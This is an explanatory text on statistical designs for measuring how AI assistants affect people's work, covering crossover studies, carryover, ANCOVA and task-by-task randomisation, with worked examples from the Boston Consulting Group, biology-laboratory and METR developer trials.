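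Drug trials usually include a gap between the two treatments, called a washout, so that the first drug can leave the body. *Cross-over designs*, a textbook chapter on evaluating interventions, explains that a washout works when an effect lasts only as long as the treatment. Its example is a device that plays masking noise to people who stutter and reduces their stuttering only while it is switched on. Teaching and speech therapy are meant to have lasting effects, which a washout does not remove.

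Using an AI assistant can affect a person's later unaided work, but it doesn't always. A student who asks a chatbot for the date of an exam learns little that would help with another question, but if the chatbot explains how absences affect grades, the student may be able to answer the next question alone.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026) describes a crossover study with a one-week washout. Participants checked two different documents stating what a piece of software must do, one with ChatGPT and one without. A week is long enough for tiredness and boredom to pass, but someone who learned from ChatGPT to look for ambiguous wording would probably still be doing so. Participants may also have used ChatGPT for other work in the meantime.

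A break helps people forget specific items, such as scans they have already read. It may also reduce short-lived effects on motivation. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the assistant, so they could not tell whether the harm would last for hours or days. If reluctance to work alone fades overnight but knowledge does not, a break could turn a negative carryover into a positive one.

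Researchers can also train participants beforehand so that they have less to learn during the study. Kitchenham and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of the Correlation in Crossover Experiments*, recommend more intensive training for software engineering experiments, with researchers tracking how participants improve before the formal test begins. This should reduce both carryover and the period effect.

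### Why testing for carryover first misleads

Carryover should show up in each group's total over the two parts. In the notation above, the manual-first total is 2μ + π + τ + λM and the AI-first total is 2μ + π + τ + λA, so the difference between them is λA − λM. This difference is hard to estimate because the two totals come from different people.

In the Maastricht study, the averages add up to 69 for the students who began alone (21% and 48%) and to 90 for those who began with the chatbot (39% and 51%). Three explanations fit this 21-point difference. Students may have learned the project rules from the chatbot and remembered them, the 30 students who began with it may have already known the rules better, or the chatbot may have been more useful on the first four scenarios than on the last four.

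Correcting the result for this apparent carryover has limited value, because the correction always cancels the data from the second part and leaves a between-subjects study. The crossover estimate of the chatbot's benefit is half of 27 − 12, or 7.5 points before allowing for rounding. Adding half of the 21 points gives 18, which is the difference between the groups in the first part, 39% − 21%.

For many years, researchers often used a statistical test to choose between the two estimates. In this two-stage procedure, they first test whether the totals differ. If the difference is significant, they compare the groups in the first part only. If not, they assume there is no carryover and use both parts. Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, recalls that Peter Freeman exposed serious flaws in the procedure in 1989. Many statisticians then rejected it, but Senn came across it more than 30 years later and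 used a simulation to show again why it fails.

One flaw is that the test rarely detects carryover. Suppose 12 people take each order, their times have a standard deviation of 6 minutes, and each person's two times have a correlation of 0.7. The crossover estimate of the assistant's effect then has a standard error of about 0.95 minutes. The difference between the totals has a standard error of about 4.5 minutes, because it includes the differences between fast and slow workers. Even at the lenient 10% significance level that researchers often use for this test, a carryover of 2 minutes would produce a significant result only about one time in eight, compared with one time in ten if there were no carryover.

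The other flaw appears when the test does give a significant result. Suppose the assistant has no effect and there is no carryover, but by chance the AI-first group contains several slow workers. They raise the group's total, so the test falsely indicates carryover, and the researchers compare the groups using only the first part. The same slow workers distort that comparison and make the assistant look harmful. With the numbers above, the first-part comparison would show a false effect in roughly four out of ten studies in which the test indicates carryover. Over all studies, the procedure would produce false effects about 9% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

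*SmartWalkCoach* (2026) makes a similar mistake. It compares two versions of an AI walking coach, one that only gives information and one that also adds motivation. The researchers included an interaction between treatment and order in their model, and wrote that if it was not significant, they could rule out meaningful carryover. But a non-significant result may only mean that the study was too small. Also, in a study with two orders and two parts, this interaction measures the period effect, while carryover would appear as a difference between the two orders.

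*Principled analysis of crossover designs* (2025) shows why better statistics cannot fully solve the problem of carryover. If earlier treatments can affect later results, a two-part study involves three effects of the assistant: its effect in the first part, its effect in the second part on people who began by hand, and its effect in the second part on people who began with AI. A study with T parts involves 2^T − 1 such effects. To estimate the second effect directly, researchers need some people who work by hand in both parts. To estimate the third, they need some who use the assistant in both. A crossover study with two orders has neither group, so it can estimate only the first-part effect without assumptions about carryover.

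Researchers should therefore choose the main analysis before they see the results, based on how much they expect people to learn from the assistant. They can still report the first-part comparison alongside the crossover estimate, and should do so if the two differ as much as 18 and 7.5 points.

### Rotating the task sets as well as the order

Researchers can also rotate the task sets in a crossover study. This 2 × 2 plan varies the order of both the conditions and the sets, which gives four groups. The table uses the office workers again, with no carryover, but now set B takes 2 minutes longer than set A.

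| Group | First part | Second part | Change in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set A alone | Set B with the assistant | −3 − 4 + 2 = −5 |
| 2 | Set B alone | Set A with the assistant | −3 − 4 − 2 = −9 |
| 3 | Set A with the assistant | Set B alone | −3 + 4 + 2 = +3 |
| 4 | Set B with the assistant | Set A alone | −3 + 4 − 2 = −1 |

Completion time changes by −7 minutes on average in the manual-first groups and by +1 minute in the AI-first groups. Half the difference, −4 minutes, is the effect of the assistant.

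A study with only groups 1 and 4 also varies the order, but everyone uses the assistant on the harder set. Its estimate is half of −5 − (−1), or −2 minutes, which is only half the true effect. Groups 1 and 3 alone would give the right answer, because everyone does set A first and the extra difficulty of set B acts like part of the period effect. The Maastricht and requirements studies both used this arrangement. Its weakness is that the totals differ if the assistant helps more with one set than the other, just as they do if there is carryover. Researchers can tell the two apart if they use all four groups, at least in a large study.

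*Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) describes a study with the full plan. Each participant completed one programming task with AI and another without, while the researchers recorded physiological responses. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the four sequences to control for learning, fatigue and differences between the tasks. The plan balances what people learn from doing a first task under either condition, but not what they learn, or fail to learn, specifically because they had AI, since both AI-first groups carry that into their manual task.

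### A crossover study of program verification

Carreira, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?*, studied 14 master's students at the University of Porto who were taking a course on Dafny, a programming language with a built-in tool that checks whether code meets a formal statement of what it should do. Each student worked on two problems, one about a queue and one about a search tree, with up to 30 minutes for each. They could use ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, for one problem and had no internet access for the other. The researchers balanced which problem came with ChatGPT and whether students had ChatGPT for the first or second problem.

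Students averaged 17.39 points out of 20 with ChatGPT and 9.36 without it, a difference of 8.03 points (95% confidence interval 4.59 to 11.47). The paper's text gives the difference as 5.04 points, which appears to be an error, because 8.03 is also the midpoint of the interval. All 14 students passed with ChatGPT and five passed without it. Only one student did worse with it.

Carreira and colleagues compared each student's two grades in a paired t-test, which has no term for the period effect. The aided grade minus the unaided grade contains τ + π for a manual-first student and τ − π for an AI-first student. With equal numbers in each order, π cancels in the average, but it still widens the spread of the differences and usually makes the test less sensitive. With unequal numbers, part of π remains in the average. If ten of 14 office workers had started by hand and practice saved 3 minutes,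 the average would exaggerate the saving by about 1.3 minutes (3 × (10 − 4)/14).

The researchers also compared grades on the two problems and found no significant difference. However, the confidence interval ran from −7.58 to 4.06 points, so one problem could have been much harder than the other. Rotating the problems guards against unequal difficulty better than this test does.

Carryover is unlikely to explain the result. If ChatGPT had no effect and λM were zero, using it first would have to lower students' scores on the later unaided problem by about 16 of the 20 points. The exact benefit is less certain, because a few students giving up on the second problem after losing ChatGPT could have added a point or two to the estimate. One student wrote no code on the unaided problem and scored 19 with ChatGPT, but this student did the unaided problem first, so losing ChatGPT cannot explain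 the missing code.

The B-Method students scored lower with ChatGPT than without it. However, they used older models, had different tasks, and always worked unaided first, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

### When people repeat the same task

Carryover can be especially strong when participants repeat the same task in each condition. Bellos, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents*, asked 12 people to make tea, pinwheel sandwiches and a dessert quesadilla, and to apply a tourniquet. Participants did each task three times, once with only its name and goal, once with paper instructions, and once with an AI agent that guided them through an augmented-reality headset. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the six possible orders of the conditions, which would put two people in each order if the groups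 were equal.

Because people obviously learn from making the same sandwich three times, Bellos and colleagues separated first attempts from those that followed another condition. These are the success rates:

| Condition | First attempt | After working unaided | After paper instructions | After the AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 20% | – | 50% | 67% |
| Paper instructions | 29% | 60% | – | 75% |
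| AI agent | 70% | 100% | 80% | – |

On first attempts, the success rate was 50 percentage points higher for people with the AI agent than for people working unaided. Among those who had begun with paper instructions, the gap was 30 points, because the unaided participants by then knew what to do. Averaging over all attempts would therefore understate how much the agent helps a beginner. First attempts took longer with the agent, averaging 187 seconds compared with 106 seconds without help.

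Unaided success rose from 20% on first attempts to 67% after the AI agent, but only to 50% after paper instructions. Bellos and colleagues accept that repetition alone may improve performance, but argue from this difference that the agent also trains people well. The sample is small for that conclusion. One reported success rate, 28.57% before rounding, matches two successes in seven attempts or four in 14. In groups of that size, one or two attempts could account for the difference between 50% and 67%. Nobody did a task unaided on both the first and second attempts, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from repetition.

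Each participant's first attempt is still informative, since nothing has carried over into it. But using only first attempts turns the study into a between-subjects comparison with very few people in each condition. Giving each participant a different recipe in each condition would have reduced the carryover but not removed it, because someone may learn from the first recipe to read all the steps before starting, and then do the same with the second.

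### How well researchers follow the guidelines

The guidelines by Vegas and colleagues deal with crossover experiments in software engineering, where researchers often compare two tools or techniques and participants are scarce. They identify four things that can affect the results: practice or fatigue, a sequence that happens to work better than another, differences between participants, and carryover. They recommend a linear mixed model instead of a simple test. For the comparisons discussed here, such a model can be written as:

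result = average + assistant + period + sequence + participant + error

The period term estimates how results change between the first and second parts. The participant term accounts for some people being better than others throughout, so the model compares each person's aided work with their own unaided work.

*Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (Frattini, Fucci and Vegas, 2024), a review that shares its main title with the guidelines, examined whether researchers who cited the guidelines had followed them. Of the 136 publications it found, 48 reported a total of 67 suitable experiments. The median experiment had 21 participants, and most participants were students.

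None of the 67 analyses modelled all four influences. Across the 268 cases (four influences in each of 67 experiments), researchers completely ignored the influence in 47%, modelled it in 24%, and said the design had made it negligible in another 10%. Frattini and colleagues object to this last claim because a crossover only spreads an influence such as practice evenly over the conditions. The influence still affects individual results, so the analysis should account for it. They expect researchers who did not cite the guidelines to do worse.

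Researchers modelled carryover in only two experiments. They tested it separately in six, a practice the guidelines discourage, and at least acknowledged it in 17. Only three experiments had a washout, which lasted 30 minutes in one and a day in another. Researchers did not report its length in the third. This was still an improvement on the 38 studies Vegas and colleagues originally reviewed, in which they found no analysis of carryover.

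The low number for carryover is a less serious problem than it may appear. In a study with two orders and two parts, the sequence term measures the difference between the two groups' totals, so it mixes carryover with differences in ability between the groups. Adding it does not change the estimated effect of the assistant when everyone completes both parts. The recommended model removes the period effect and allows for differences between people, but the carryover term (λM − λA)/2 remains in the estimate.

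## Studies with a group that never gets the assistant

A crossover study can have carryover effects because half of its participants work unaided after using the assistant. Researchers can avoid this by having some people work unaided throughout. In one design, everyone does a first task alone, and the researchers then randomly assign each person to do a second task with or without the assistant. A simpler between-subjects design omits the unaided first task.

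### Randomising after an unaided first task

In a fixed-order study, nobody does the second task set unaided, so researchers can't measure from its participants how much people improve through practice alone. In the earlier office example, the estimate of this practice effect came from people outside the study. Randomising participants after the first task creates an unaided group within the study, and researchers can subtract its improvement from that of the assisted group.

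δ is the difference in difficulty between the two task sets. As before, π is the period effect, τ is the effect of the assistant, and λM is the carryover from manual work.

| Group | Change from the first part to the second |
|---|---|
| Unaided, then unaided | π + δ |
| Unaided, then with the assistant | π + δ + τ + λM |

The difference between the two changes is τ + λM. The carryover from AI work, λA, does not appear because nobody works by hand after using the assistant. With λM included, the study measures how much the assistant helps people who have just done a similar task by hand.

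Researchers should tell participants which group they are in only after the first task. People who know that help is coming might make less effort on that task.

### Subtracting the first score or adjusting for it

There are two common ways to use the first result. A change-score analysis subtracts each person's first result from the second and compares the average changes in the two groups. Analysis of covariance (ANCOVA) is a regression that predicts the second result from the first result and the person's group:

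second result = a + b × first result + effect × group + error

Here "group" is 1 for people with the assistant and 0 for people without it. The slope b is the share of an initial difference between two people that remains in the second part. ANCOVA estimates b from the data, whereas subtraction fixes it at 1.

The choice matters when chance puts slower or weaker people in one group. Suppose the assisted office workers happen to start 2 minutes slower than the others:

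| Group | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided throughout | 20 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Assisted on the second set | 22 minutes | 15 minutes |

A slow first time is partly bad luck, so suppose that only half of the initial gap would persist (b = 0.5). The assisted group would then have taken 18 minutes on the second set without help, so the assistant saved 3 minutes. Comparing only the second times ignores the slower start and underestimates the saving at 2 minutes. Subtracting the unassisted group's improvement from the assisted group's gives 7 − 3 = 4 minutes, which is too high because some of the slow starters' improvement would have happened anyway. ANCOVA gives 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 minutes.

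Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, showed mathematically that change scores are correlated with first scores, usually negatively. People who start low therefore tend to gain more, and subtracting the first score from the second doesn't remove the first score's influence on the comparison.

Averaged over many random assignments, all three methods give the right answer, but ANCOVA's estimates usually vary least. If results are equally spread out in both parts and the correlation between a person's two results is r, the variance of the subtraction estimate is 2(1 − r) times the variance from comparing the second results alone. For ANCOVA, the factor is 1 − r², which equals (1 − r)(1 + r). Since 1 + r cannot exceed 2, ANCOVA is at least as precise as subtraction, apart from a small loss of precision from estimating b.

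| Correlation between the two results | Variance with subtraction | Variance with ANCOVA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

If the correlation between the first and second results is below 0.5, subtracting the first results is worse than ignoring them. At high correlations, ANCOVA has little advantage over subtraction. The statisticians Vickers and Altman, quoted in *Simulation-based power calculations for planning a two-stage individual participant data meta-analysis*, put that threshold at about 0.8.

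This reasoning depends on random assignment. *The Ancova model for comparing two groups*, a statistics tutorial, stresses that the two methods generally test different hypotheses. After randomisation, the groups differ at the start only by chance, so both methods estimate the same effect. If people choose whether to use the assistant, the groups may differ in lasting ways, and the two methods can give conflicting answers even in a very large study.

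### The Boston Consulting Group experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes a large experiment of this kind with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The experiment took place around June 2023 and used the version of GPT-4 available at the end of April 2023. A working paper came out in September 2023. The journal version appeared only in 2026, but its results are for a model that is now more than three years old.

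The researchers randomly assigned each consultant to one of two kinds of work. For 385 of them, the main task was to develop a new shoe, with 18 questions on topics such as market segments and advertising copy. Pretests had shown that GPT-4 did this well. The other 373 advised a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet they received looked complete, but interview notes contained details that changed the answer. The researchers designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful human guidance.

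Each consultant first did a similar task without AI, either planning the launch of a new drink or analysing the company's sales channels. The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to one of three groups: no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with videos and documents on how to write good prompts. Results could affect bonuses, so people in every group had a reason to try hard.

| Average result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with prompt training |
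|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe task: quality out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe task: questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe task: time to reach the last question | 84 minutes | 61 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Brand task: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand task: time taken | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Brand task: coherence out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe task, consultants with GPT-4 did better on every measure. On the brand task, they finished sooner and argued more persuasively, but their share of correct recommendations, averaged over the two AI arms, was 19 percentage points lower than that of consultants without AI. The paper's abstract gives this as "19% less likely", but the relative fall is about 23%. Consultants with prompt training had the lowest accuracy, possibly because they trusted GPT-4 more, although the gap between the two AI arms could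 be due to chance (p = 0.08).

The brand task is good evidence that an assistant can make skilled people less accurate. But it was a single case designed to make GPT-4 fail, so firms can't use it to estimate how much of their ordinary work carries the same risk. A newer model might solve it.

On the brand task, GPT-4 alone appeared to save 407 seconds, with a standard error of 122. After the researchers adjusted for each person's time on the first task and for background characteristics such as time at the firm, the saving fell to 280 seconds and the standard error to 96. Much of the original difference probably arose because the group given only GPT-4 happened to contain faster workers. The researchers would have needed about 60% more people to get the same precision without adjustment.

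The slope on the first completion time was 0.68, so subtracting that time would have overcorrected. Subtraction would have overcorrected even more on the shoe task, where the slope for quality was only 0.17. If the scores on the drink and shoe tasks were equally spread out, it would have increased the variance of the estimate by about two thirds, compared with ignoring the first score. Adjusting by regression changed the shoe task results very little, but did no harm.

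This low slope also weakens the widely discussed finding that weaker consultants gained the most from GPT-4. The supporting chart splits the AI users into halves by their scores on the first task and shows how much each half improved on the second. With a slope of 0.17, most of the gap between the halves would have closed without any AI, through regression to the mean. A fairer test would use the unaided group to compare low scorers with and without GPT-4, and high scorers likewise.

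### Eight weeks in a biology laboratory

When a task takes weeks, it is rarely practical for participants to repeat it in a second condition, so separate groups make more sense. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a trial in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked through five tasks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Together the tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers used only a harmless virus.

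All participants received four hours of training in using LLMs. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without some of their usual safety filters. They blocked LLMs, including AI summaries in search engines, on the internet-only group's devices. The trial therefore measured what LLMs add to websites and videos. This comparison was demanding because both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

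The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) and five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%) did so. The table gives differences between the groups, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Positive figures in the first column and negative figures in the second favour the LLM group.

| Outcome | Difference in success rate, percentage points | Difference in time to success, days |
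|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | +0.1 (−1.3 to 1.5) |
| Pipetting | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | −3.3 (−10.2 to 3.7) |
| Cell culture | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | −6.0 (−11.1 to −1.0) |
| Molecular cloning | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | +0.4 (−1.5 to 2.3) |
| Virus production | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | −1.4 (−4.0 to 1.2) |
| RNA measurement | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | −0.8 (−1.9 to 0.3) |

The interval for the main outcome excludes the rise of about 22 points that the researchers expected when they planned the trial, but not a rise of 6.9 points, which would roughly double the internet group's success rate. Far fewer people in that group succeeded than the 19% the researchers had expected, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that LLMs made no difference.

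The researchers compared the average time participants went without succeeding, counting those who never succeeded up to the end of the study. On cell culture, this average was 33.3 days with LLMs and 39.3 without. Participants worked on several tasks in parallel, so the six-day difference reflects their progress through the whole programme and may not mean that they spent fewer hours on cell culture. This was the only one of the six time differences whose interval excluded zero, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The near-zero time difference on the core sequence carries little information because almost nobody finished it.

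The researchers later pooled the five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLM access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis uses more of the data than the main outcome does, but they chose it after the planned analyses had given unclear results. A modest benefit from mid-2025 models is plausible, and much stronger models have come out since.

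### Earlier trials with information workers

Two earlier trials gave clearer results on shorter tasks. Edelman, Ngwe and Peng (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI on Information Worker Productivity*, tested Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into office software. In one trial, 147 people looked up information, summarised a recorded meeting and wrote a blog post. According to Microsoft, which employed the researchers, those with Copilot took 29 minutes 42 seconds and those without it took 42 minutes 6 seconds, a time ratio of 0.71. In the other trial, 163 people searched files, emails and a calendar. Those with Copilot took 17 minutes 54 seconds and those without it took 24 minutes 18 seconds, a ratio of 0.74. Accuracy did not differ significantly in either trial.

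Cambon, Hecht and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Early LLM-based Tools for Enterprise Information Workers Likely Provide Meaningful Boosts* that Microsoft's researchers had chosen tasks likely to suit AI and that the saving across all office work was probably much smaller. The company's researchers later studied real workplaces in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), an experiment with 7,137 people at 66 firms in which they gave randomly selected workers access to an AI tool.

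### More people, uneven dropout and resentment

A between-subjects study needs far more participants than a within-subject study of equal precision, which is partly why field experiments need large samples. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined three field experiments covering 4,867 software developers. Access to a coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%. Having every participant do a first task unaided reduces this uncertainty if the results predict later performance well, but it takes up everyone's time.

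Randomly assigned groups may not stay comparable if people leave. If the unaided participants who find the tasks hardest drop out, the apparent effect of AI shrinks, because those who remain have a higher average score. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives this example but wrongly concludes that the dropouts inflate the effect. Suppose ten unaided people average 60% and the assisted group averages 75%. If two unaided people who would have scored 20% leave, the remaining eight average 70%, and the apparent benefit falls from 15 points to 5. If capable people leave the unaided group out of boredom, the apparent benefit grows instead.

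In the biology trial, 64 people in each group attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, so dropout was almost equal. The researchers kept everyone in the main analysis and counted those who left as not having completed the tasks. When only regular attenders were included, the LLM group's advantage in cell culture rose from 13.6 points to 17.2 and became statistically significant. That comparison is less reliable, because having an LLM may have influenced who kept coming. When the outcome is a score or a time, researchers have no such obvious value to give people who leave. If everyone first does a task unaided, researchers can at least check whether the people who left one group were weaker than those who left the other.

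Unaided participants who know that others have an assistant may also change how hard they work. They may lose heart, which makes the assistant look better than it is, or try harder to prove themselves, which makes it look worse. *Principles and Guidelines* calls these effects resentful demoralisation and compensatory rivalry. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, warns that some participants may use AI anyway, perhaps "after hours".

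Over the weeks of the biology trial, the internet group became more convinced that LLMs would have helped them, while the LLM group became less convinced that LLMs did help. Even so, both groups reported similar levels of frustration and effort. The researchers accepted only volunteers who agreed to random assignment, and they paid everyone by the hour with a bonus for finishing. Unaided workers could feel more resentment in an office where their colleagues have the tool, and an employer could reduce it by promising them access as soon as the study ends.

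## Studies that assign the assistant task by task

Researchers can also randomise tasks instead of people. Each participant has a list of tasks, and the researchers randomly decide whether AI is allowed for each task. As in a crossover study, everyone works both with and without the assistant, but they switch many times instead of once.

### How frequent switching deals with practice

Write πₖ for the change that practice or fatigue has made to a person's result by task k. As before, τ is the effect of the assistant. If the tasks are equally hard, then:

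average with AI − average without AI
= τ + (average πₖ over the AI tasks − average πₖ over the unaided tasks)

In a fixed-order study, the AI tasks all come last, so the bracketed term contains the whole period effect. If a coin flip decides whether each task uses AI, the AI tasks are as likely to come early as late, and the term is zero on average.

Suppose an office worker does eight equally hard tasks. Practice takes a minute off each new task, and the assistant saves 4 minutes whenever it is available. These are the times in minutes:

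| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided throughout | 20 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Fixed order | 20 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 12 (AI) | 11 (AI) | 10 (AI) | 9 (AI) |
| Coin flips | 20 | 15 (AI) | 18 | 13 (AI) | 12 (AI) | 15 | 14 | 9 (AI) |

The fixed order gives averages of 18.5 minutes alone and 10.5 with AI, a saving of 8 minutes, which is twice the true saving of 4. The coin flips give averages of 16.75 and 12.25, a saving of 4.5 minutes, which is half a minute too high because the AI tasks happened to fall slightly later than the others. Such errors can overstate or understate the saving, and they shrink as researchers add tasks and people.

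Some carryover also cancels out. If using AI on one task makes the worker faster on the next, whether or not AI is allowed for it, aided and unaided tasks benefit equally often. But a lasting lesson that helps only with unaided work biases the estimate more here than in a crossover study. In the earlier crossover example, a quicker method learned from the assistant lowered the estimated saving from 4 minutes to 3, because only half of the participants used the assistant first. With task-by-task assignment, the estimate would fall to nearly 2 minutes, because almost every unaided task comes after some AI use.

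Assigning the assistant task by task suits work that comes in many short, separate pieces, such as support tickets or software fixes. It would not have suited the eight-week biology trial, in which participants had only a few long tasks.

### METR's trial with early-2025 tools

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who had worked on their own project for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

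The developers listed real work they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, split where possible into tasks of two hours or less. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, the researchers flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI.

When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. When AI was not allowed, they could not use generative AI, including LLM-based autocomplete, but could still use search engines. Another developer usually reviewed the finished code, and participants reported how long they had worked before and after the review. METR paid participants $150 an hour.

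The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. A fair coin gives a split at least this uneven about one time in ten. To estimate the effect of allowing AI, the researchers fitted this regression:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast without AI) + error

Here "AI" is 1 if the developer was allowed to use it and 0 otherwise. Logarithms turn the effect into a proportion, so a rise from 10 minutes to 15 counts as much as one from 60 to 90. The time ratio is exp(β). The forecast has the same role as the first score in ANCOVA, because it accounts for some tasks being bigger than others. Developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so its result could not influence the forecasts.

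Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had saved them time.

The raw averages differ by more, 34%. Tasks with AI allowed happened to be somewhat bigger. They were forecast to take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the other tasks. Dividing 1.34 by 116/106 gives about 1.22, so unequal task size explains most of the gap between 34% and 19%. Much of the rest probably comes from the logarithms, which give less weight to a few very long tasks.

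### How far the slowdown can be trusted

The design removes the period effect only if the order of the tasks does not depend on the coin flips. Developers in this trial chose their order after learning which tasks allowed AI. If they did the unaided tasks first, while they were fresh, the AI tasks would have taken longer even if the tool was useless or mildly helpful. No developer reported doing this, but Becker and colleagues could not rule it out. They could have prevented it by asking developers to commit to an order before the flips, although that would have made the work less natural.

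Participants mostly followed the rules. In the screen recordings the researchers checked, developers did not prompt an AI model in 16% of the tasks that allowed it, and they used AI in 3 of the 54 tasks that prohibited it. Both make the two conditions more alike, so they would hide part of a slowdown but could not create one.

Unfinished tasks could have biased the result if developers had abandoned the hard ones in only one condition. They failed to complete seven unaided tasks and six with AI allowed. Excluding every developer with an unfinished task gives a slowdown of 21%. Developers deliberately dropped another 24 tasks, most often because they proved too hard. The researchers reviewed these and found no sign that developers dropped them because AI was allowed or disallowed.

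The recordings also supported the reported times. Where recordings were available, the estimated slowdown was 25% based on their length and 24% based on the times developers reported.

Even when tasks are fixed in advance, the amount of work can still vary. A developer with AI might write extra tests or polish a feature because it seems easy. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when AI was allowed, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16), and longer code is not necessarily more useful. Those who said that AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the others, which is evidence against extra work as the cause of the slowdown.

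A bigger limitation is that the confidence interval treats the 246 tasks as independent, although they came from only 16 people. AI appeared to slow down three quarters of them, and that proportion might differ in another group of 16 developers. The lower end of the interval is close to zero, so the trial gives good evidence against a large time saving for these developers and weaker evidence of a slowdown among experienced developers in general.

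A slowdown is plausible in this setting because the developers knew their projects well, and the slowdown was larger on tasks for which they rated themselves as experienced. They accepted fewer than 44% of the changes Cursor generated, and spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks checking and cleaning up AI output. Only one participant had more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and that developer was faster with AI. Practice with the tool may explain this, but heavy use of AI may also have slowed the developer's unaided work.

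Most of the work took place in February and March 2025. Newer tools can carry out whole programming tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could only partly complete, so the 19% figure applies to early-2025 tools and is weak evidence of how AI affects developers now.

### The late-2025 experiment

During 2025, many developers began using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can edit files and run programs for long stretches without help. METR started a second experiment in August to measure the effect of newer tools. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they no longer trusted the method.

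Ten of the original developers took part again, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer. Together they supplied data on more than 800 tasks. The researchers again flipped a coin for each task, but the pay was now $50 an hour. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

| Experiment | Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
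| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

At face value, a task that takes 100 minutes by hand would take 119 minutes with the early tools and 82 with the later ones. However, the first figure covers all 16 original developers, while the second covers only the ten who returned. Both late-2025 intervals include zero, so these data alone do not show that AI saved time.

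After the first trial, the researchers suggested that AI might help more in small, new projects. The new developers worked on more such projects, yet their estimated saving was smaller. With intervals this wide, the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

### Why METR distrusted the data

Some of the problems arose before tasks were randomly assigned. These leave a fair comparison between the tasks in the study, but those tasks no longer represent developers' ordinary work. Problems that arose after assignment can distort the comparison itself.

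More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. If those who refused are the ones AI helps most, the study understates the average benefit among developers. The lower pay probably made this worse.

Among developers who did join, 30% to 50% said in surveys that they had not submitted certain tasks because they did not want to risk doing them unaided. One told METR they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. Leaving out such tasks also makes AI look less useful than it is.

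Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes by hand. AI halves the time on four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it cuts the total from 1,000 minutes to 800, a saving of 20%. If the developer leaves three of the four tasks that AI speeds up out of the study, the remaining seven take 700 minutes by hand and 650 with AI. The measured saving falls to 7%, even if the tasks are assigned at random and timed accurately.

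TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and found evidence consistent with this. The estimated saving was 6% over all tasks and 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a substantial benefit from AI. If developers were more likely to withhold tasks with a high forecast benefit, the overall figure is too low. The difference between the two estimates is modest, but the withheld tasks may be more extreme than any that developers submitted.

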